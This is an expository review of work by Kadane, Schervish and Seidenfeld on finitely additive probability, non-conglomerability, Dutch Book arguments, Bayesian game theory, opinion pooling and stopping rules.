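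The probability that I = 3 and J ≠ 1 is 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/16. The probability that I = 3 and J = 1 is 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32, because the lottery adds nothing to the probability of any particular number. Given that I = 3, the probability that J = 1 is therefore 1/3. It is also 1/3 given any other value of I, yet the overall probability that J = 1 is 1/2.

*The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities* (1984), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, proves an upper bound on such gaps. Any finitely additive probability is a unique mixture of a countably additive part and a part with no countably additive component, and the gap cannot exceed the weight of the second part. In Dubins's example, the second part is the lottery, which has weight 1/4, and the gap is 1/6.

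Two bets turn the gap into a conflict between preferences:

| Bet | If J = 1 | If J ≠ 1 | Expected value overall | Expected value given any I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odds bet on J = 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Rival bet | −1.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.13 |

The person prefers the even-odds bet now, but would prefer the rival bet after learning the value of I, whatever it was. This violates dominance over the partition by I, the principle that an option that is better in every cell is better overall. The person could also lose money. If they held the rival bet, they would pay 0.10 to exchange it for the even-odds bet, and another 0.10 to change back after learning I.

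That loss depends on trading at two different times. De Finetti's criterion concerns bets made all at once, and the opponent then needs infinitely many bets to guarantee a loss. The person buys a $1 ticket on J = 1 for 50 cents. For each whole number n, they also sell a $1 ticket on J = 1 for 33⅓ cents, with the sale called off unless I = n. Exactly one sale goes through, the payoffs on the two tickets cancel, and the person loses about 17 cents in every case.

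De Finetti allowed only finitely many bets at a time, which blocks this Dutch Book. If the opponent stops at n = 10, there is about a one-in-four chance that I is larger than 10. J = 1 then has probability .998, so the person almost always gains 50 cents. These gains balance the losses, as they should for fair bets.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The restriction does not remove the violation of dominance, though, because the table compares only two bets. Seidenfeld and Schervish use it to show that three claims, all attractive to de Finetti and Savage, are inconsistent:

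1. Coherent belief reduces to rational preference, so the generalised Dutch Book argument sets the standard for coherence.
2. Finitely additive probability is coherent.
3. Rational preferences may lack constant prizes.

A defender of finite additivity can say that the rival bet does not dominate. If we list the outcomes by both I and J, the even-odds bet does better whenever J = 1. The rival wins in every case only if we list the outcomes by I alone and treat a ticket on J as the prize, and that ticket is itself a gamble. This is a good reply for someone who believes that some prizes have a settled value. If none do, every prize is a gamble on something further, and there is no reason to apply dominance to the list by I and J but not to the list by I alone.

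Savage's seventh postulate shows the role of constant prizes in finitely additive probability. His first six postulates settle preferences only among acts with finitely many possible prizes. The seventh extends this to other acts by requiring that a person who likes act f at least as much as each prize that g might give also like f at least as much as g. Savage showed that this postulate does not follow from the others with an example in which prizes have utilities from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and each act's value is its expected utility plus the probability of a prize arbitrarily close to 1.

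In de Finetti's lottery, let g pay 1 − 1/n when n comes up, and let f pay the same on even numbers and 0 on odd ones. Then g scores 1 + 1 = 2 and f scores ½ + ½ = 1. The person prefers f to every prize g could pay, but prefers g to f. The seventh postulate rules out these preferences but allows ordinary expected utility, even when the probability is only finitely additive. It can do both because it compares f with each of g's prizes as a constant. A version that compared f with uncertain tickets, cell by cell, would also rule out the preferences in Dubins's example.

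Seidenfeld and Schervish understandably find the choice among the three claims hard. Without the reduction to preference, de Finetti loses his reason for calling incoherent beliefs irrational. Insisting on constant prizes makes the theory more demanding than either he or Savage intended, and the yen example shows that preferences may not reveal which prizes are constant. The remaining option is to require countable additivity, which both de Finetti and Savage declined to do.

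### Improper priors

In chapter 2.5, *Statistical Implications of Finitely Additive Probability* (1986), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discuss improper priors, which statisticians often use when they want a prior that favours no value of an unknown quantity. An example is a density of the same height along the whole number line. The area under it is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, although combining it with data usually produces one. A merely finitely additive probability can represent such a prior as an actual probability, with 0 for every bounded interval and 1 for the whole line. But this allows non-conglomerability to arise in ordinary inference.

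One of their examples comes from the statistician Mervyn Stone. A four-sided die has faces marked e+, e−, μ+ and μ−. Someone rolls it many times and writes down each result, but whenever a symbol directly follows its opposite, they erase both. A player sees the record only after one last roll and must give a probability that this roll caused an erasure. Given the record before that roll, the probability is 1/4, or 0 if the record was blank.

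Suppose the player starts with a flat prior over all possible earlier records. A final record that is not blank could have come from four of them: one to which the last roll added the final symbol, and three with an extra symbol that the last roll erased. The flat prior makes these four equally probable, so the player gives an erasure a probability of 3/4, and 70 cents seems a good price for a $1 ticket on an erasure. Given any earlier record, however, the player should expect to lose at least 45 cents.

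The physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), blamed such results on careless use of infinity. He wanted people to do all calculations on finite sets and take the limit last, and non-conglomerability cannot arise on a finite partition. He also pointed out that the flat prior does not match the die. After 40 rolls, a particular record of length 20 can arise from about 10¹⁴ sequences of rolls, while a record of length 40 can arise from only one sequence.

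A bounded version of the example supports him. Suppose every earlier record of up to 50 symbols is equally probable. Each length has about three times as many records as the length before, so most records are near the maximum length. About two thirds of the time, the final record has 50 or 51 symbols, which rules out an erasure. In the remaining third, the probability of an erasure is 3/4 (or 1 if the record is blank), so the average is about 1/4. As the bound grows, the records that rule out an erasure get longer, and the infinite version has no such records.

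Jaynes was right about where the 3/4 comes from, but his rule does not refute someone who holds a merely finitely additive opinion without having reached it by taking a limit. The rule is more useful as advice to statisticians who adopt an improper prior for convenience. They can check whether a bounded prior would give similar answers for the data they are likely to see. In Stone's example, it would not.

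### Should probability be countably additive?

De Finetti's own case against countable additivity began with uniform distributions, which everyone accepts on a finite set or a bounded interval. He saw no reason to forbid them on the whole numbers, where countable additivity forces some finite set of numbers to have, say, 99 per cent of the probability. He found it strange that a formal axiom should impose such a constraint "instead of being neutral", in a passage the philosopher Colin Howson quotes in *Beyond finite additivity* (2024).

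The main reply is a Dutch Book with infinitely many bets, of the kind that Jon Williamson defended in 1999. Someone who gives every number in the lottery a probability of 0 should be willing to give away a ticket on each number that pays $1 if that number wins. One ticket must win, so they are certain to lose $1. But if any infinite collection of bets is allowed, the same argument would also rule out the ordinary uniform distribution on an interval, since it gives each point a probability of 0 and there could be a ticket on every point.

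Even countably many bets on a fair coin can form a Dutch Book, as Vann McGee showed with a sequence that Josiah Lopez-Wild describes in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*. On the first bet, the bettor loses £1 if the first toss is heads and wins £3 if it is tails. On the second, the bettor loses £4 if the first toss is tails and wins £12 if the first tail is on the second toss; otherwise the bet is off. Each later bet cancels the previous win and offers a larger one a toss later. Every bet has an expected gain of £1, yet anyone who takes them all loses £1 whatever happens. The coin's probabilities are countably additive, so exposure to an infinite Dutch Book cannot by itself be a sign of irrationality.

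But McGee's stakes grow without limit. The statistician David Freedman proved that if the running total of the bets must stay within fixed bounds, probabilities are open to a Dutch Book exactly when they are not countably additive. Lopez-Wild prefers a different condition, that the expected value of the first n bets must approach the expected value of them all. This does not work if we calculate expected values with the person's own probabilities. Giving away any finite number of lottery tickets has an expected cost of 0, and giving away all of them costs a dollar, so the condition would exclude the Dutch Book that the argument needs, which Freedman's condition allows.

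The remaining dispute is whether someone who accepts each bet must also accept the infinite package. Howson argues that requiring this begs the question, and it is hard to disagree, because pricing the package by adding up infinitely many prices assumes countable additivity for prices. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), he had already defended de Finetti's reasons and called the coherence argument against them mistaken. But he accepted that, in a finitely additive setting, one cannot always update by moving to one's earlier conditional probabilities. In Dubins's example, that rule takes a person from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever they learn about I. Bayesians who value the rule may well prefer to accept countable additivity.

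De Finetti had a second criterion of coherence, based on forecasts instead of bets. Forecasts are incoherent if some rival set of forecasts has a lower total squared error in every state. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, show that merely finitely additive probabilities can satisfy this criterion even when it combines countably many forecasts. In the infinite lottery, for example, forecasts of 0 for every number have a total error of exactly 1. If number n is drawn, a rival that gives each number n a forecast of qₙ has an error of 1 − 2qₙ plus the sum of all the squared forecasts. For the rival to have a lower error in every state, that sum must be less than 2qₙ for every n. This is impossible, because the sum can be finite only if the forecasts shrink towards 0. So whether the infinite lottery is incoherent depends on whether we test opinions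 by betting or by forecasting.

Savage stopped at finite additivity for a more technical reason. He wanted to assign a probability to every set of states, and no countably additive extension of ordinary length to all sets of points on a line gives shifted copies of a set the same size. Yang Liu finds this inconclusive because Savage's theory, as Savage knew, can also work with a restricted class of events, so a decision maker need not worry that some exotic sets have no probability. Liu notes that supporters of countable additivity also appeal to convenience, since it keeps subjective probability in line with standard mathematics, although there is also a rich finitely additive theory.

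In *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, the economist Maxwell Stinchcombe (1997) is more concerned about the decisions that Savage's theory permits. A lottery ticket that pays 1/n dollars when n comes up always pays something, but its expected value is 0, so the theory lets a person be indifferent between the ticket and nothing. Stinchcombe adds states until the probability becomes countably additive. In Dubins's example, the lottery's quarter of the probability would move to new states where I is larger than every whole number and J = 1. The probability of J = 1 would then be 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, and the gap would close. But the person would have to take seriously draws that are not whole numbers, which the lottery de Finetti described does not include.

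Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld later found that even countably additive probabilities can be non-conglomerable. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) extends their 1984 work to partitions with uncountably many cells. A uniform distribution on an interval is countably additive, but it is not additive over all the interval's points, since each has probability 0 and together they have probability 1. Under some technical assumptions, any probability that is not additive at a given infinite size is also non-conglomerable in some partition of at most that size.

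The result uses de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability, in which one can condition directly on any nonempty event, even one with probability 0. In the standard theory of Andrey Kolmogorov, countably additive probabilities are generally conglomerable, so a defender of countable additivity can reject de Finetti and Dubins's theory. But Kolmogorov's theory also has a difficulty, because the probability given an event of probability 0 can depend on which variable we use to describe the event. For any two variables, the values where this happens have a total probability of 0, but chapter 2.5 shows that with uncountably many variables it can happen with positive probability.

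## Games, pooled opinions and shared evidence

Part 3 of the collection returns to several decision makers, but they no longer have to agree on a joint choice. Some play against each other, while others look at the same data, each with their own prior opinion.

### Playing against an opponent

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show a coin. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and pays him a dollar if they do not. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The only equilibrium here is for both players to toss their coins, which gives each an expected gain of zero.

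Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (chapter 3.1), start from Ann's uncertainty instead. She doesn't know which side Bob will show, just as she doesn't know whether it will rain. She should therefore form a probability and maximise expected utility. If she thinks Bob will show heads with probability .6, showing heads has an expected value of .6 − .4, or 20 cents, and tossing her coin has an expected value of zero.

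On this view, it matters little whether a game has two players or many, or whether one player's gain is another's loss. Repetition matters more, since earlier rounds are evidence about the opponent. Kadane and Larkey also think the search for equilibria blurs the difference between advising a player and predicting what people will do. Chapter 3.1 opens with a passage in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, set subjective probability aside in favour of long-run frequency.

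Harsanyi's *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) objects that this throws away information, because the players know that they are rational and expect each other to be rational. How useful that information is depends on the game. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* describes a result that Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce published in 1984. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on, we can conclude only that they will avoid strongly dominated strategies, and any that become dominated once those are removed. A strategy is strongly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the opponent does. No strategy is dominated in matching pennies, so Ann can keep her .6.

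Harsanyi must therefore also assume that there is one right expectation for rational players to have, and a subjective Bayesian has no reason to accept that assumption. He also makes a more modest point, that equilibria can help a player form reasonable expectations even about imperfectly rational opponents. This point is compatible with Kadane and Larkey's approach.

Chapter 3.2, *Equilibrium, Common Knowledge, and Optimal Sequential Decisions* (1992), by Kadane and Seidenfeld, is about games in which players take turns. Suppose Ann can take $3 or pass. If she passes, Bob gets $10 and can keep it or split it equally with her. Ann reasons backwards from Bob's move. She assigns a probability of .7 to Bob splitting the money, so passing is worth $3.50 to her, and she passes.

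If Bob then keeps the money, their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because she would have been better off with the $3. She still made the best choice given her opinion, and she did not need to know what Bob would do. Morris DeGroot and Kadane argued in 1983 that, in general, backward induction is enough to find optimal play, which need not be an equilibrium or depend on common knowledge of the players' choices.

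Others dispute all of this. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argue that common knowledge of rationality should lead players to a refined equilibrium. Robert Aumann reconciles Bayesian and game-theoretic rationality through the broader notion of correlated equilibrium, but he assumes that the players start from a common prior, which subjective Bayesians say they need not have. Cristina Bicchieri questions backward induction when players have too little common knowledge or too much. If it were common knowledge that Ann would take the $3, for instance, Bob could not make sense of having a move.

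Finitely additive strategies bring non-conglomerability, the gap between an event's probability and its conditional probabilities, into game theory. Abraham Wald devised a game in which each player names a whole number. *Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2017) uses a version in which Ann receives 1 if her number is at least as large as Bob's, and 0 otherwise. If one player uses a countably additive strategy, the other can name a number large enough to win almost always.

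Now suppose both players use de Finetti's lottery. Given any number of Bob's, Ann's is larger with probability 1, so if we average over her number first, she expects to win 1. If we average over his number first, she expects 0. *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies* (chapter 3.3), by Schervish and Seidenfeld, shows that the player whose number is averaged first has the advantage. They propose taking a weighted average of the expectations from the two orders. With equal weights, this game is worth ½, which is fair. Flesch and colleagues show that a single fixed order would also give every such game a value, but in Wald's game that value would favour one player completely.

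### Why a Bayesian would randomise

Ann has no reason to toss her coin, because the value of a toss is an average of the values of heads and tails, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. By the same argument, there seems to be no reason to randomise experiments, since a Bayesian could choose the most informative allocation of patients to treatments. Savage wrote in 1961 that this conclusion "does not sound right; and it is not right".

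Kadane and Seidenfeld discuss the puzzle in chapter 3.4, *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*. They reject a traditional defence, going back to Fisher, in which randomisation lets experimenters judge whether the result is surprising compared with what other random allocations might have produced. This comparison violates the likelihood principle, according to which the evidence in the data depends only on how probable the actual data are under each hypothesis. Kadane and Seidenfeld would not randomise if only one decision maker mattered, but they note that people also run experiments to prove hypotheses to others. *In Defense of Randomization* takes up this point.

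Suppose a good result in a drug trial has a probability of .8 if the drug works and .2 if it does not. A reader thinks there is a .3 chance that the doctor steered healthier patients towards the drug, in which case a good result has a probability of .9 either way. For this reader, a good result has a probability of .83 if the drug works and .41 if it does not, so it raises the reader's probability that the drug works from .5 to only .67. If a coin had allocated the patients, that probability would rise to .80. The doctor, who knows that there was no steering, reaches .80 with or without the coin.

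But a fixed rule outside the doctor's control might reassure the reader just as well as a coin. Berry and Kadane (1997), in *Optimal Bayesian Randomization*, construct a model in which randomising is strictly optimal. Its most important feature is that several parties make different decisions and observe different data. Kadane and MacEachern (2014), in *Toward Rational Social Decisions*, ask when Bayesians who choose with later Bayesians in mind can be modelled as a single Bayesian. When they can, the standard argument against randomising applies to them again.

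### Pooling opinions before or after the evidence

Suppose two experts give a hypothesis H probabilities of .2 and .8, and a group wants to combine them into one number. The experts then see evidence that is four times as probable if H is true than if it is false, and they update to .50 and .94. The group could pool the original opinions and update the result, or let the experts update and pool afterwards. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same answer.

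| Equal-weight pool | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | .80 | .72 |
| Geometric average | .80 | .80 |

The geometric pool takes the square root of the product of the experts' probabilities for H, does the same for its negation, and rescales the two results to add to 1. This amounts to taking the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which are 1/4 and 4 at first and 1 and 16 after the evidence. The evidence multiplies each expert's odds by 4, so it multiplies the mean by 4 too. The same holds with unequal weights if they sum to 1. If the group multiplied the odds together instead, it would count the evidence twice.

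Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that under certain regularity conditions only geometric pools have this property. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986; chapter 3.5) describes all the externally Bayesian rules and gives conditions under which the group must use a geometric average. Some such conditions are necessary because a group that always doubled the geometric mean of the odds would also get the same answer whether it pooled or updated first, but it would give probability 2/3 to a hypothesis that both experts put at 1/2.

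Geometric pooling has its own drawbacks. Suppose H can be false in two ways. The first expert gives these probabilities of .72 and .08, and the second gives them .02 and .18. The experts still give H probabilities of .2 and .8, but pooling over three possibilities instead of two raises the group's probability for H from .5 to .625. The group also gives the second way a probability of .1875, although neither expert gives it more than .18. Both experts would prefer to sell a ticket that pays $1 if H is false in the second way for 18.5 cents, but the group would refuse, which violates the weak Pareto condition.

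Arithmetic averages avoid that problem but make the group's opinion depend on when it pools. A group that keeps both opinions, as Part 1 of the collection recommends, avoids both problems but has no single probability to report.

Averaging of either kind also makes most sense when the experts differ in their priors and share their evidence. Suppose two people each start with a probability of .5 for H, and each sees independent evidence that is four times as probable if H is true as if it is false. Both reach .8, so any average of their opinions is also .8. But their combined evidence supports odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of .94. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (2025), Babic, Gaba, Winkler (from chapter 2.1) and a fourth author propose working out the group's probabilities from the evidence behind the members' opinions, instead of combining the opinions alone. Their method agrees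 with multiplying the odds when the signals are independent and the prior is uniform.

### When evidence brings agreement

The two experts could also wait for more data. After three pieces of evidence like the first, their probabilities would be .94 and .996, and after five, .996 and .9998. Savage used results of this kind to defend personal probability against the charge that it makes science a matter of taste. In chapter 3.6, *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (1990), Schervish and Seidenfeld strengthen that defence.

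They build on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out. Two people see the same endless stream of data and update by conditional probability. Their priors must be countably additive and give probability 0 to the same events. Then, with probability 1 under either prior, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events shrinks to zero. The data need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution.

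Schervish and Seidenfeld extend this from pairs to communities. If the community is finite, or its opinions are all weighted averages of finitely many opinions, the largest disagreement between any two members goes to zero with probability 1. They prove a weaker result for larger communities that are compact, which roughly means that finitely many members come close to representing everyone. After enough data, any two members named in advance will probably be close, and the same amount is enough for every pair, but some members may still be far apart, depending on the data.

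Even this can fail in a community that is not compact. Suppose its members give H probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on without end. Any two of them will come to agree, but however strong the evidence for H becomes, some members will still be nearly sure that H is false. This happens because their initial probabilities approach 0, and evidence does not change the opinion of someone who gives H a probability of 0.

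The theorems also do not establish how long agreement will take, and shared data do not reconcile people's values. *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* (1990) contrasts the convergence results with the impossibility of a Bayesian compromise, which holds however small the difference in probabilities. For Dick and Jane, the size of the failure is proportional to that difference, so more data would at least make the problem less serious.

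### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Agreement would be worth little if an experimenter could choose the conclusion in advance. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examine this worry in chapter 3.7, *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*. The worry goes back to a discussion between Savage and British statisticians, published in 1962 in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*.

One of Savage's examples was an experiment with six successes in a hundred trials. The experimenter may have planned to run a hundred trials or to continue until the sixth success. If p is the chance of success, the probability of the data is proportional to p⁶(1 − p)⁹⁴ under both plans, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion about p in either case. A frequentist who wants an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over repetitions, would report 6/100 under the first plan and 5/99 under the second.

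Peter Armitage thought that ignoring the stopping rule counted against Bayesian methods. Someone who samples until the data are far enough from a hypothesis can mislead anyone who does not know the stopping rule. With a 5 per cent significance test after every observation, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is about 19 per cent by the tenth observation, and it approaches 100 per cent as sampling continues. Armitage asked whether a Bayesian could be misled in the same way.

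Savage replied that an experimenter can no more be sure of sampling until the evidence supports a false conclusion than build a perpetual-motion machine. He imagined an urn that holds either three red balls and a black one, or three black and a red one. The experimenter draws balls, putting each one back, and hopes to make the evidence favour "mostly red" by more than 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so the experimenter needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is only 1/27.

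The general reason is that a prior probability equals the expected value of the posterior. The prior probability of H is the sum, over all possible results x, of P(x) × P(H given x). If every result raised the probability of H, this average would exceed the prior, which is impossible.

The same equation limits what optional stopping can do. Suppose H has a prior probability of .1, and the experimenter will stop when its probability reaches .9. If the chance of ever reaching .9 is q, those cases contribute at least .9q to the average. So .9q cannot exceed .1, and q is at most 1/9. With Savage's urn, q is exactly 1/9. Raising the probability of "mostly red" from .1 to .9 multiplies its odds by 81, which takes four more reds than blacks. That is certain to happen eventually if the urn is mostly red and has a chance of 1/81 if it is mostly black, so the overall chance is .1 + .9 × 1/81 = 1/9.

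The argument needs countable additivity if the experiment has no time limit. The chance of reaching .9 within n draws is at most 1/9 for every n, but only countable additivity guarantees that the chance of ever reaching it is the limit of these chances. With a merely finitely additive probability, a conclusion can be foregone. In Dubins's example, an experimenter can raise the probability that J ≠ 1 from 1/2 to 2/3 by revealing I, whatever its value. The probabilities of the values of I add up to only 3/4, because the lottery's share is not assigned to any particular number. The sum of P(x) × P(H given x) is therefore 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, which matches the prior but is no longer an average over everything that could happen.

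Such a person might pay to avoid free evidence. Suppose they can bet on J = 1, winning $3 if it is true and losing $2 if it is not. The bet is now worth 50 cents to them. After learning I, they would value it at 3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3, or −33 cents, and turn it down. They can foresee this, so they would pay up to 50 cents to avoid learning I before deciding.

For a countably additive Bayesian, free evidence cannot have a negative value. In the same bet on Savage's urn being mostly red, the prior is 1/2. A red draw would raise the probability to 3/4 and make the bet worth $1.75, while after a black draw the person would decline the bet. The two colors are equally likely to be drawn, so the opportunity to bet is worth 87.5 cents with a free draw and 50 cents without one.

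A defender of finite additivity could tell the person to look at I and take the bet anyway, as they would have done before looking. They would then have no reason to pay, but they would be acting against the opinion they hold when they bet. The Bayesian statistician Michael Goldstein later wrote a paper, *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (2001), about this "seemingly paradoxical" result of finite additivity.

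### Onlookers and later objections

In chapter 3.8, *When Several Bayesians Agree...* (1996), Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld consider an onlooker who shares the investigator's statistical model but has a different prior. Anyone who shares the model of the urn can accept the figure of 1/81, because it does not depend on a prior. The chapter studies a harder case, in which measurements have normal errors around an unknown mean μ and the investigator and onlooker both have normal priors for μ.

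Suppose the investigator wants to become nearly sure that μ is positive. This may never happen if μ is clearly negative. The onlooker's normal prior allows for that possibility, so the onlooker does not regard the conclusion as foregone. Someone convinced that μ is exactly 0 would regard it as foregone, because random fluctuations will eventually take the data past any fixed level of significance. The chapter ends with an improper prior, for which the guarantee against foregone conclusions fails.

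Savage had discussed a similar case with Armitage. He granted that if μ is very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to convince you that it is positive, but pointed out that you began very sure that μ was not close to 0. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 10, for example, the probability that μ lies within .01 of 0 is about .0008.

David Cox replied that such a prior partly prejudges the issue. When a very large sample gives a very small average, μ is plausibly either 0 or in a narrow band nearby, and the prior puts hardly any weight on that band. I. J. Good suggested a prior density that rises to infinity near 0. Savage accepted that common priors were often poor models of opinion, but he thought this was a reason to find better priors, not to use a procedure that conflicts with every prior.

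Savage learned from George Barnard in 1952 that stopping rules are irrelevant, but Barnard later limited the principle to choices among specified alternatives. He thought the stopping rule mattered when a scientist has only one hypothesis and asks whether the data fit it. If a researcher tests for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at one in ten thousand, Barnard thought, we should look at how long that took. Savage answered that the alternatives in this example are clear enough, since a person with such powers would presumably score above chance.

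Frequentists still raise the objection. Mayo, who defends error-based methods, argues that a stopping rule changes how often a procedure would mislead us, and so is part of what the data show. This criticism is strongest against flat priors. An experimenter who uses one can sample until the 95 per cent interval for μ excludes 0, and will succeed even if μ is 0. A Bayesian can reply that the flat prior gave that exact value no probability. That is fair if the Bayesian really holds that opinion, but many statisticians use flat priors only as a convenient default, and for them the stopping rule is worth reporting.
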